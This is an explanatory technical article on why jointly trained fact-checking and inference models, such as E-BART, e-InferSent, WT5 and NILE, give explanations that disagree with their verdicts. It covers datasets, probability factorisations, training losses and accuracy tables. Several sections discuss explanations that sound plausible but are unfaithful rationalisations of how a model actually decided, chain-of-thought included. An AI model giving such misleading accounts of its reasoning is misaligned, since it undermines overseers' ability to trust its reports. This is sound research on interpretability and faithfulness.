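# Inconsistency between verdicts and generated explanations in jointly trained models

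## What it means for a verdict and its explanation to disagree

Automated fact-checking models read a claim and some evidence, then decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The model's verdict is the label it chooses: supported, refuted or not enough information. Some models also write an explanation, a sentence or two meant to justify the verdict. A joint model learns both tasks together and outputs both. The usual alternative is a pipeline, in which one model gives the verdict and a separately trained one writes the explanation. The two outputs can disagree in either arrangement. Developers of joint models hope that shared training will keep the explanation consistent with the verdict, but it is not obvious that it does.

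*E-BART*, by Brand, Roitero and colleagues, presents a joint model of the same name with a sample of its outputs. One of the sample claims is that CBS is the network that aired the American sitcom The Millers. The evidence is a Wikipedia passage, which states that the series ran on CBS. E-BART correctly gives the verdict "Supports", but its explanation states that the series aired on CBS and then adds that "it does not say whether it was the network that aired it". Someone who read only the explanation would probably answer "not enough information".

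Brand and colleagues present this output as a sign that the model can indicate when it has found no relevant evidence, not as a fault. They cite it again when they report that E-BART's explanations make people more sceptical of claims. This reading seems generous, because the passage did contain the relevant evidence, and the first half of the explanation repeats it. Unless the explanation is wrong to imply that the evidence was too thin, the verdict had no basis. Extra scepticism is also of little benefit when the claim is true.

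### Claim verification and natural language inference

*FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) set out the version of claim verification that E-BART and many other systems follow. Annotators wrote single-fact claims from sentences in popular Wikipedia pages and altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping in a different person or place. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each claim one of the three verdicts. For "supported" and "refuted", they also selected the sentences that justified the verdict. A system tested on FEVER likewise has to search Wikipedia, select sentences, and reach a verdict from them.

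Under the annotators' cautious rule, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right verdict is "not enough information". The rule also bears on E-BART's output for the claim that the film Marnie had a director known as "The Master of Nothing". The evidence names Alfred Hitchcock, "The Master of Suspense". E-BART answers "Refutes" and explains that the director was Hitchcock, the Master of Suspense, but the dataset's label is "not enough information". Brand and colleagues side with their model, though the label is defensible by the Shakira rule, since a director can have two nicknames. Either way, E-BART's verdict and explanation agree with each other and disagree with the dataset. In the Millers output, the verdict is correct but the explanation argues for a different one, a problem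 that accuracy scores don't reveal.

Natural language inference has no search step. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard dataset, SNLI, which was built from photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false one.

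Tying both sentences to a single scene ensured that they described the same event. Without that, a sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific may not contradict one that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, because they could be about different boats. Comparing two explanations also requires checking that they describe the same event.

The last step of fact-checking is an inference problem if the evidence is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Thorne and colleagues name retrieval as the key difference between fact-checking and inference, and the final stage of their baseline system is an inference model they picked for its score on SNLI. *WikiCheck* (2021) recasts FEVER as SNLI-style pairs of claim and evidence sentence. The baseline in *FEVEROUS*, a dataset that adds tables to the evidence, predicts verdicts with a classifier already trained on several inference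 datasets.

Inference is therefore a convenient test bed. Everything the model needs is in the input, so a failed search can't explain a mismatch, and researchers have far more human-written explanations than they do for fact-checking. However, the "neutral" label concerns one sentence, while FEVER's "not enough information" is a judgement about the whole of Wikipedia. Photo captions are also much simpler than medical claims, for example. Findings from inference should carry over fairly well to the step from evidence to verdict, but less surely to a complete fact-checker.

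### Where the explanations come from

A joint model learns to explain by imitating examples, so it matters who wrote them and what they knew at the time.

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues showed crowd workers each SNLI pair with its correct label and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential, then explain why the label was correct. One worker explained the contradiction between the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". The team graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason or repeated the hypothesis.

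Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash created the explanations in e-FEVER by having GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, summarise the retrieved evidence for a subset of FEVER's claims. Where GPT-3 found the evidence insufficient, it produced a stock "null" explanation. The verdict labels still came from FEVER's human annotators. As Brand and colleagues describe it, this procedure does not ensure that the label and explanation match, so a joint model trained on e-FEVER may well learn from some examples in which they disagree. Brand and colleagues trained one version of E-BART without the null explanations, which left 40,702 of the 50,000 training examples. *EX-FEVER* (2023), which introduced a later dataset with human-written explanations, warns that nobody can guarantee the quality of e-FEVER's machine-written text.

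For the PUBHEALTH dataset, presented in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) collected explanations that journalists had written for fact-checking and news sites. Some of these give reasons for the verdict. For example, the claim that watching Peppa Pig raises the risk of autism is false, according to its explanation, because neither the Harvard study behind it nor the study's supposed author exists. But when a claim comes from a news headline, the dataset treats it as true because a reputable agency ran it, and the explanation is just a summary of the story. Kotonya and Toni trained separate models for verdicts and explanations, and left making the two compatible to future work.

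CoS-E covers multiple-choice questions about everyday life, so the "verdict" is the chosen answer. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave crowd workers each question with its correct answer and asked them to justify the answer. One worker was asked to justify "have fun" as the answer to what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". In the first version of the dataset, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. This is a simple form of label leakage, in which an explanation's wording reveals the verdict whether or not it conveys any reasoning.

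| Dataset | What the model judges | Size | Possible verdicts | Author of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Premise and hypothesis | 570,152 pairs | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | None |
| e-SNLI | The SNLI pairs | About 570,000 pairs | As SNLI | Crowd workers |
| FEVER | Claim, against Wikipedia | 185,445 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough information | None (evidence sentences only) |
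| e-FEVER | FEVER claims with retrieved evidence | 67,687 claims | As FEVER | GPT-3 |
| PUBHEALTH | Health claim, against an article | 11,832 claims | True, false, mixture, unproven | Journalists |
| CoS-E | Commonsense question | 8,560 questions (first version) | One of three answers | Crowd workers |

None of these explanations records how a model reached a verdict. They record how a person, or GPT-3, would argue the case.

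### Three different failures

Researchers use "inconsistent" for several things that call for different tests.

In a **verdict-explanation mismatch**, one output contains an explanation that supports a different verdict from the one given, as with The Millers. A reader can spot the mismatch from that output alone. The problem also occurs outside small fact-checking models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asks language models whether code meets its requirements, and its scoring scheme has one category for "no" answers with a rationale that the code is correct, and another for the reverse. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) grades fact-checking models and gives a coherence score of zero whenever the reasoning indicates one label and the response assigns another.

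A **contradictory explanation pair** is two explanations that the same model writes for two different inputs and that cannot both be true. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found such pairs by automatically searching for inputs that produce them. One premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the model answered entailment, because "Snowboarding is done outside". For the hypothesis that the guy is outside, it answered contradiction, because "Snowboarding is not done outside". Each explanation fits its own verdict, so a check that looked at one output at a time would pass both.

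**An explanation can agree with the verdict without describing how the model reached it.** SNLI pairs the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" and labels the pair a contradiction. The word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and cues like it let a model that never sees the premise pick the right label 67% of the time. Suppose a joint model answers "contradiction" because of that one word, then writes that a man cannot inspect a uniform while asleep. The explanation is sound and supports the verdict, but it is not why the model chose that verdict.

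Some evidence suggests that explanations are harder to produce from such cues than labels are. Models that Camburu and colleagues trained on e-SNLI hypotheses alone got 66 of the first 100 test labels right but only about 7 of the 100 explanations. A good explanation is therefore a reasonable sign that the model used the premise. But a joint model may use the premise only to write the explanation and still base its verdict on the word "sleeping".

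### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual terms for two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also separates faithfulness from correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a valid argument for the right answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even a correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way, as in the uniform example.

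A mismatch between a verdict and its explanation counts against the explanation's faithfulness. Under one common working assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. But agreement does not show that an explanation is faithful. For example, a classifier could decide by cue words and pass its verdict to a text generator that writes the best case for it. With a competent generator, this system would pass a consistency check nearly every time, even though its explanations would contain no information about how the classifier works.

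Real systems come close to this. Rajani and colleagues trained one version of their explanation generator with the answer already in its input, followed by the word "because". They called the result rationalization and did not count it as commonsense reasoning. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) forces incorrect verdicts on a fact-verification model and examines the justifications it gives. Some justifications support a different verdict, which is a mismatch. Others support the imposed verdict by citing only the evidence that favours it, or evidence that was never supplied. These count as consistent, but they cannot describe how the model reached the verdict, because the experimenters chose it.

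Contradictory pairs are harder to interpret. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about one image, explaining the first answer with "there is a dog" and the second with "there is no dog". Perhaps one explanation misdescribes the model's processing. Or perhaps the model detected the dog when processing one question but not the other, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in the decision. A contradictory pair shows that at least one of these problems occurred, but finding out which takes further work.

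Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation. It cites work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, which means those methods cannot be explaining the model. Faithfulness remains hard to measure in current language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that assessing it relies on proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process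 directly.

Consistency checks can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a single counterexample is too easy to find to be informative, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. On that view, the Millers output alone is weak evidence about E-BART, and researchers would learn more from how often the model produces such outputs.

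The distinction affects what can be claimed for joint training. Brand and colleagues argue that pipelines do not describe their own decision processes, and that a joint model's explanations "more closely reflect the decisions" behind its verdicts. This is a claim about faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg would hold it to the same tests as any other, since they consider a model's built-in interpretability only a claim until it is verified.

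## How joint models produce the two outputs

Whether Brand and colleagues' claim is plausible depends partly on how a joint model connects its two outputs. "Joint" describes only the training. Some joint models generate the explanation without access to the verdict. Others produce the verdict first and pass it to the component that generates the explanation, while E-BART generates the explanation first and then produces the verdict. Mismatches can arise differently in each arrangement.

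A little notation makes the differences easier to see. Let x be the input (a claim with its evidence, or a premise with its hypothesis), y the verdict and e the explanation. A joint model defines p(y, e | x), the probability that it produces a particular verdict and a particular explanation together for that input. The chain rule of probability splits this quantity in either order:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

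Both versions hold for any model. The designs differ in which pieces the network computes and whether it leaves out one of the dependencies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the joint case as drawing both outputs from p(y, e | x), without specifying their order.

### Two outputs side by side

Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Explaining Veracity Predictions with Evidence Summarization*, built their model on T5, a pretrained language model from Google. T5 has an encoder, which turns input text into numerical features, and a decoder, which generates text from those features. In this model the encoder processes the claim and its evidence, and the decoder writes a summary of the evidence to serve as the explanation. Meanwhile, two small layers turn the encoder's features into a verdict. Neither output passes through the other, so the factorisation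 is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x)

For a given input, the verdict and the explanation do not influence each other. They still tend to agree, because they draw on the same features and training pushes both towards the right answer. But if the features are ambiguous, the classifier can output one verdict while the decoder generates an explanation that supports another.

Cekinel and Karagoz give the example of a PUBHEALTH claim, labeled true, that according to a study too many Americans still drink too much. The model's summary repeats that Americans drink too much and adds "even if they don't drink at all on any given day". Cekinel and Karagoz consider the summary consistent with the label and say that it can count as an explanation of the model's reasoning. The summary is consistent in that it restates the claim, but the added clause makes no sense. The decoder seems to have included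 a finding that 64 percent of men and 79 percent of women drank nothing on a given day, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt the claim. The classifier cannot take account of how the decoder used that finding.

An earlier model, presented in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), mixes the two tasks more thoroughly. It works on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Its explanations are extractive, meaning that it copies four sentences from the fact-checker's long report. For training, the team marked the sentences in each report that overlapped most with the fact-checker's own short justification. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, processes the claim and the report. Its features then pass through "cross-stitch" layers, which hold separate features for each task and blend them in learned proportions. The verdict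 layer can therefore use information that helps to pick sentences, and the sentence-picking layer can use information that helps to predict the verdict.

However, the blending happens before either output exists. The verdict layer has no information about which four sentences the model will copy, so the factorisation is the same as for the T5 model. Copying protects against invented facts, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the verdict. For example, the dataset includes a claim, rated half-true by PolitiFact, that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. PolitiFact's report describes the 1969 spill as the largest by volume, but also quotes scientists who said that far smaller spills have been devastating. If a model answered "half-true" and copied only the sentences about the size of the 1969 spill, its explanation would be accurate but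 would support a more favourable verdict.

A toy calculation illustrates how often parallel outputs might conflict. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, the verdict layer picks the right one on 90% of claims, the explanation argues for the right one on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both outputs are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and they agree there too, because there is only one wrong verdict. The outputs therefore agree on 82% of claims and conflict on 18%, although each is wrong on only 10%.

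In a real model, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the encoder misses a negation in the evidence, both outputs will probably be wrong. If q is the share of claims that both outputs get wrong, the toy model's agreement is 80% + 2q. This ranges from 80%, if the two never fail on the same claim, to 100%, if they always fail together. A shared encoder presumably raises q, but the architecture alone doesn't determine by how much.

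### Verdict first

Camburu and colleagues trained a model called e-InferSent on e-SNLI. It encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, as lists of numbers u and v, and combines them into one list of features:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

The last two parts are the absolute differences and the products of the matching entries in u and v. A classifier turns f into probabilities for the three labels. A decoder, which produces one word at a time, writes the explanation from the same f. To tie the explanation to the verdict, the team put the label word ("entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral") at the start of the explanation, as if the decoder had already written it. The factorisation becomes

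p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The explanation can now depend on the verdict, but not the other way round. The label's influence on the explanation is also fairly weak, because the decoder receives the label only once, at the beginning, while it receives f as its starting state and again with every word. If the features point weakly towards entailment and the classifier narrowly picks contradiction, the design doesn't determine whether the explanation will follow the features or the label.

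*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduces WT5, a model built from T5 that has no separate classifier. T5 treats every task as turning input text into output text, so the verdict is a word that the model generates. To request an explanation, the user puts "explain" before the input. The model then outputs the label, the marker "explanation:" and the reason. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". *FRAME* (2022) describes such models as generating a single sequence, in which the label's tokens (words or pieces of words) come before the explanation's.

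The factorisation is the same as for e-InferSent, but the label has a more direct route into the text. Each new token depends on the input and on every token so far, so the verdict is available at each step of the explanation:

p(e | x, y) = p(e₁ | x, y) · p(e₂ | x, y, e₁) · p(e₃ | x, y, e₁, e₂) · …

When the input lacks the word "explain", WT5 outputs only a label. This let Narang and colleagues train it on datasets in which only some examples have explanations. But asking for an explanation changes the input, and nothing forces the model to give the same verdict in both modes, so the verdict might differ from the one it would give if asked for the label alone.

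Putting the verdict first should make mismatches rarer than in the parallel design. In the toy example's terms, a decoder whose explanations support the label it receives 98% of the time produces 98% agreement, whether the labels are mostly right or mostly wrong. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, object that such agreement is little evidence of faithfulness. They argue that training on explanations may improve such a model, but that nothing makes its explanation match its reason for choosing the label, which is settled before the first word of the explanation is produced.

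### Explanation first

E-BART reverses the order, writing the explanation before computing the verdict. Brand and colleagues built it on BART, a pretrained model that, like T5, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the claim and evidence, and the decoder writes the explanation. The decoder then runs again over the finished explanation, and a small network computes the verdict from the decoder's internal state at the end of the text. The state at each word can draw on the explanation only up to that word, so only the final state covers all of it.

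p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Here the verdict can depend on the explanation, which gives some support to what Brand and colleagues claim. But x still appears in the last factor, because the decoder has access to the encoder's features of the claim and evidence throughout. Its final state can therefore carry information that is missing from the explanation, and the classifier may rely mostly on that information.

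The Millers output looks like a case of this, since E-BART chose "Supports" after writing that the evidence left the question open. Although the classifier had access to the whole explanation, it may have relied on the evidence, or on the first half of the explanation, which supports the claim.

Current language models often work in this order too, using chain-of-thought reasoning to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives chain-of-thought reasoning the same factorisation as E-BART. The thesis warns that a coherent and plausible chain of reasoning may still be an after-the-fact rationalisation of the answer.

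### Pipelines that pass the verdict through the explanation

A stricter design removes x from the last factor. Camburu and colleagues also trained a pipeline in which one network writes an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and a second, separately trained network chooses the label from the explanation alone:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | e)

In this pipeline, the input can affect the verdict only through the text of the explanation. This works on e-SNLI because its explanations usually reveal the label. A classifier that received only the explanations got 96.83% of the test labels right. Camburu and colleagues point out that other kinds of explanation would not reveal the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so the label cannot be inferred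 from the explanation alone.

Part of that 96.83% probably comes from wording rather than content. Annotators reused stock patterns, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues detected near-copies of these templates automatically and had 11% of the explanations rewritten, but the patterns persisted. A version of E-BART trained on e-SNLI began one explanation with "Just because a young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet". Anyone familiar with the dataset could guess "neutral" from the first two words. This label leakage weakens the pipeline's apparent guarantee.

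Kumar and Talukdar base their criticism on this leakage. They argue that the first network must already have inferred the correct label to write an explanation in that label's style, so the second network only has to recognise the style. On this account, the pipeline resembles a verdict-first model, with the verdict implicit in the explanation's phrasing. The argument is convincing for template-like explanations but weaker when the explanation states a fact that the second network needs to choose the label.

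Their own system, NILE, writes an explanation for every possible label before it chooses one. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on the human explanations for a single label. Given a premise and hypothesis, each copy writes the best case it can for its own label. A fourth model, the "explanation processor", scores the three candidates, and the system outputs the label with the highest score together with the explanation written for that label. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the candidates for entailment, contradiction and neutral, then

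p(y, t₁, t₂, t₃ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x) · p(t₃ | x) · p(y | x, t₁, t₂, t₃)

and e is whichever candidate belongs to y. A variant called NILE-PH drops x from the last factor, so that the processor receives only the explanations.

In Kumar and Talukdar's illustration, the premise describes a white dog jumping to catch a red and green toy, and the hypothesis is that an animal is jumping to catch an object. The entailment candidate, "A dog is an animal", scores 0.8. The neutral candidate, "The object may not be a toy", scores 0.2. The contradiction candidate, that a dog can't jump to catch a toy and an object at the same time, scores zero.

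The displayed explanation comes from a generator dedicated to the chosen label, so it can mismatch the verdict only if that generator produces text that doesn't support its label. This system is also easier to test than the other designs, because researchers can alter a candidate explanation and check whether the verdict changes.

NILE also has the leakage problem. Kumar and Talukdar noticed that a processor with access to the premise and hypothesis could identify an entailment-style explanation by its form, then predict from the premise and hypothesis alone whether the pair was an entailment, without using the explanation's content. To counter this, they added training examples that pair an input with explanations of the right style taken from other inputs, and trained the processor to score the genuine explanation higher. They acknowledge that the processor could still learn other biases.

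The displayed explanation may also give only part of the reason for the verdict. In one version of the processor, evidence against the contradiction candidate raises the score for entailment. The model could therefore predict entailment mainly because the explanation for contradiction was poor, while the user sees only the explanation for entailment.

### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the reference answers. For e-InferSent, Camburu and colleagues used

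L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Writing y* for the correct label and e* for the human-written explanation, the two parts are

L_label = −log p(y* | x)

L_explanation = −Σⱼ log p(e*ⱼ | x, y*, e*₁, …, e*ⱼ₋₁)

The first part of the loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The second part is small when the model gives a high probability to each word of the human explanation in turn. E-BART's loss has the same form, except that the label's probability also depends on e* and the explanation's probability does not depend on y*.

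The weight is needed because the parts differ greatly in size. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, L_label is about 0.11. If it gives each word of a 20-word explanation a probability of 0.5, L_explanation is about 13.9. Developers have chosen quite different weights:

| Model | Order of the outputs | Weight on the verdict | Weight on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent | Verdict first | 0.6 | 0.4 |
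| WT5 | Verdict first | Same for every token | Same for every token |
| Cekinel and Karagoz, on PUBHEALTH | Parallel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cekinel and Karagoz, on e-FEVER | Parallel | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Parallel | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The weights are not directly comparable across models, because the scales of the two losses vary from model to model. Atanasova and colleagues found that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked best because they brought the two losses to roughly the same size.

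Whatever the value of α, no term in the loss compares the verdict with the explanation. L_label compares the verdict with the reference verdict, and L_explanation compares the explanation with the reference explanation. Suppose two versions of the parallel toy model are each tested on 100 claims. In version A, the verdict and the explanation are wrong on the same 10 claims. In version B, the verdict is wrong on 10 claims and the explanation on a different 10. If every error adds the same amount to the loss, the two versions have the same total loss. Training therefore doesn't favor version A, even though its outputs agree on all 100 claims and version B's agree on only 80.

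The loss indirectly encourages agreement between the verdict and the explanation. If each reference explanation agrees with its reference verdict, a model that reproduced both perfectly would never contradict itself. In a verdict-first model, training also teaches the decoder which arguments usually follow which label. But these effects depend on the model's accuracy and on good data, and they are weakest on claims that are hard for the model.

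Two teams also chose between trained models without selecting for agreement between the verdict and the explanation. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that gave the best label accuracy. Atanasova and colleagues kept the version whose extracted sentences overlapped most with the reference justifications.

A joint model's training loss can include a term for agreement between the verdict and the explanation. In *MEVER*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) add such a term, which they call a consistency regulariser, to a model that checks claims against both text and images. The model averages its decoder's word scores over the whole explanation, and a small classifier predicts a second verdict from that average. The regulariser penalises errors in this second verdict. It also penalises the distance between the second verdict and the model's actual one,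 measured in both directions by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The whole term has a weight of 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the usual losses.

Unlike the plain joint loss, this term rewards agreement with what a small classifier predicts from the explanation, which may differ from what a person would conclude. Averaging also discards word order. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the explanation refutes a claim by stating that one language model's accuracy is higher than another's. Swapping the two names would reverse the argument but might barely change the average.

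### What changes between training and use

During training, a model that produces its outputs in sequence usually generates the second from the reference version of the first, but in use it must rely on the first output it generated itself.

During training, e-InferSent's decoder always receives the correct label, followed by a human explanation of that label. At test time it receives the classifier's prediction, which is wrong for about 16% of pairs. Consider the e-SNLI premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" with the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck. The correct label is entailment, but suppose the classifier predicts neutral. The decoder then has to generate an explanation from the label "neutral" and the features of an entailment pair, a mismatch that never occurred in training. It might follow the label and write that leaning over a truck doesn't imply touching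 it, which is wrong but matches the verdict. Or it might follow the features and write that leaning over the truck does imply touching it, which is right but contradicts the verdict.

Camburu and colleagues' manual grading doesn't show which happens more often, because they graded explanations only where the predicted label was correct. They reasoned that a wrong label could not lead to a correct explanation. WT5 also learns to explain reference labels but then has to explain its own predicted labels.

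In E-BART, the gap between training and use affects the classifier instead. During training, the classifier computes the verdict from a decoder that has processed the reference explanation, which can make the verdict very easy to predict. For the claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, the reference explanation in e-FEVER is "Janet Leigh was capable of writing". This is the claim with the negation removed, so "Refutes" follows almost mechanically. E-BART's own explanation is that Leigh wrote four books, including two novels. That is a better explanation, but the classifier has to infer that someone who wrote four books is capable of writing. E-BART got this verdict right, but a classifier trained on explanations like the reference one may have had little training on the kind of explanation E-BART generates.

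A classifier that learned to rely on the explanation will give a wrong verdict when the explanation is wrong, so the two outputs will agree. If it learned to rely on the evidence instead, the verdict may still be correct, but it will conflict with the explanation. A lower mismatch rate in E-BART could therefore come from better explanations or from verdicts that repeat the explanation's errors.

The parallel models avoid this problem because neither output is an input to the other. In NILE, it arises in the generators instead. Each generator trains only on pairs that carry its own label, but in use it must generate an explanation for that label on every pair, including those where the label is wrong. This can produce claims like the odd one about the dog, the toy and the object. NILE's processor, however, trains on machine-written candidates, so its training includes rejecting bad ones.

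### Training examples that disagree

A joint model can also learn mismatches from its training data. The joint loss is lowest when the model's outputs follow the same pattern as the training examples, including any mismatches. If 5% of those examples paired a verdict with an explanation for a different verdict, a verdict-first or explanation-first model that fitted the data perfectly would produce mismatches about 5% of the time.

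The e-FEVER dataset can pair the label "supported" with a null explanation because its verdicts came from FEVER's annotators, while GPT-3 wrote the explanations from automatically retrieved evidence. This can happen when the automatic search missed the sentence that an annotator had relied on. Null explanations make up nearly a fifth of the training set. The Millers output has the same combination of label and explanation. A model could certainly learn this pattern from such examples, though the similarity doesn't prove that they caused the Millers output.

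The Marnie example shows the opposite conflict. Its label is "not enough information", but an accurate summary of the evidence reads like a refutation. The example comes from the development set, which developers use for evaluation, and the explanation Brand and colleagues print is from E-BART, not GPT-3. But if the training set contains similar claims, the model learns to attach "not enough information" to text that supports "refuted".

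Because of doubtful labels like these, Brand and colleagues also reported accuracy without the "not enough information" claims, and Cekinel and Karagoz did the same. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but examples with doubtful labels still affect training.

Narang and colleagues found that many of the human-written explanations in CoS-E were low quality or made no sense. For example, one question was about what you fill with ink to print. The answer was "printer", and the explanation was "health complications". A model trained to imitate such explanations learns to produce ones that may have nothing to do with the answer.

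Dataset builders can prevent much of this by making sure whoever writes the explanation knows the verdict. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct label when it generated explanations for their dataset of claims about scientific charts, and annotators then checked and corrected the text. For *EX-FEVER*, annotators wrote each claim and its explanation with the verdict already decided, and inspectors returned unsatisfactory work for revision. The guidelines required explanations of refuted claims to point out the part that conflicts with the evidence, and explanations of claims unrelated to the evidence to state that there was no information to verify them. Rules like these should produce examples in which the verdict and explanation agree, but they also make the verdict easy to guess from a stock phrase.

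## Joint models compared with separate ones

Researchers can train a joint model and a set of separate models on the same examples, then compare the accuracy of their verdicts, the quality of their explanations, and how often the two outputs agree. Improving one of these may not improve the others. For instance, a model's verdicts could become more accurate while its explanations repeat the old mistakes, which would make the two outputs agree less often. Most of the experiments measure accuracy or explanation quality. The most direct test of agreement is an experiment with E-BART.

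The separate models also vary. Some researchers train two unconnected networks, one to give verdicts and one to write explanations. Others use a pipeline that derives the verdict from the explanation alone. A joint model might beat that kind of pipeline because its verdict can draw on the original input, rather than because of shared training.

### Accuracy of the verdicts

On e-SNLI, learning to write explanations has almost no effect on accuracy. Camburu and colleagues trained their network five times with explanations and five times without, using a different random seed each time. Label accuracy averaged 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without. Runs of the same model typically varied by about a quarter of a point, so there is no sign of a real difference. Their two pipelines, which chose the label from the explanation alone, scored about two points lower, at 81.59% and 81.71%.

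Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, made similar comparisons with T5. Explanations again made little difference on e-SNLI, but on CoS-E the joint model was 4 to 6 points less accurate than a model trained on answers alone. Dataset size may be part of the reason, since the first version of CoS-E has 7,610 training questions and e-SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs.

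Their pipeline did much worse on CoS-E. It got 53.47% of the answers right on the first version, against 64.84% for the joint model, although it used two copies of T5 instead of one. But the second copy received only the explanation and the answer choices, not the question. For the question about the hamburger, it would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. Even with human-written explanations, the second copy got only 84.84% right, while a model that also received the question got 90.42%. Some of the pipeline's deficit therefore comes from hiding the question rather than from training the parts separately.

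In fact-checking, Brand and colleagues compared the jointly trained E-BART with Separate-BART, a control that uses one BART model for verdicts and another for explanations. The control was slightly more accurate, at 78.9% against 78.2%. On the original FEVER data, E-BART was about three points more accurate than DOMLIN, an earlier system that retrieves the same evidence. Brand and colleagues say this comparison isolates E-BART's contribution, but DOMLIN uses a different pretrained model, BERT, so the gain may come from BART. Separate-BART's accuracy suggests that joint training contributed little to it.

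Atanasova and colleagues found a slight benefit from joint training. On 1,255 test claims, their joint model had a macro F1 of 0.323, compared with 0.313 for their separate model. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each verdict, then averages the scores over the six verdicts. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that learning to pick out explanatory sentences helps the verdict layer find the right evidence, which is plausible because the fact-checkers' reports average 904 words.

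Cekinel and Karagoz found that joint training could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the base model. They tested T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions. On PUBHEALTH, joint training slightly lowered T5's accuracy but raised Flan-T5's by three points.

| Dataset and base model | Source | Joint model | Verdict-only model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, InferSent | Camburu and colleagues | 83.96% | 84.01% | −0.05 |
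| e-SNLI, T5 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 90.81% | 90.95% | −0.14 |
| CoS-E (first version), T5 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 64.84% | 69.16% | −4.32 |
| CoS-E (later version), T5 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 55.61% | 61.75% | −6.14 |
| e-FEVER without null explanations, BART | Brand and colleagues | 78.2% | 78.9% | −0.7 |
| e-FEVER, T5 | Cekinel and Karagoz | 75.26% | 73.61% | +1.65 |
| e-FEVER, Flan-T5 | Cekinel and Karagoz | 79.91% | 78.87% | +1.04 |
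| PUBHEALTH, T5 | Cekinel and Karagoz | 70.32% | 71.05% | −0.73 |
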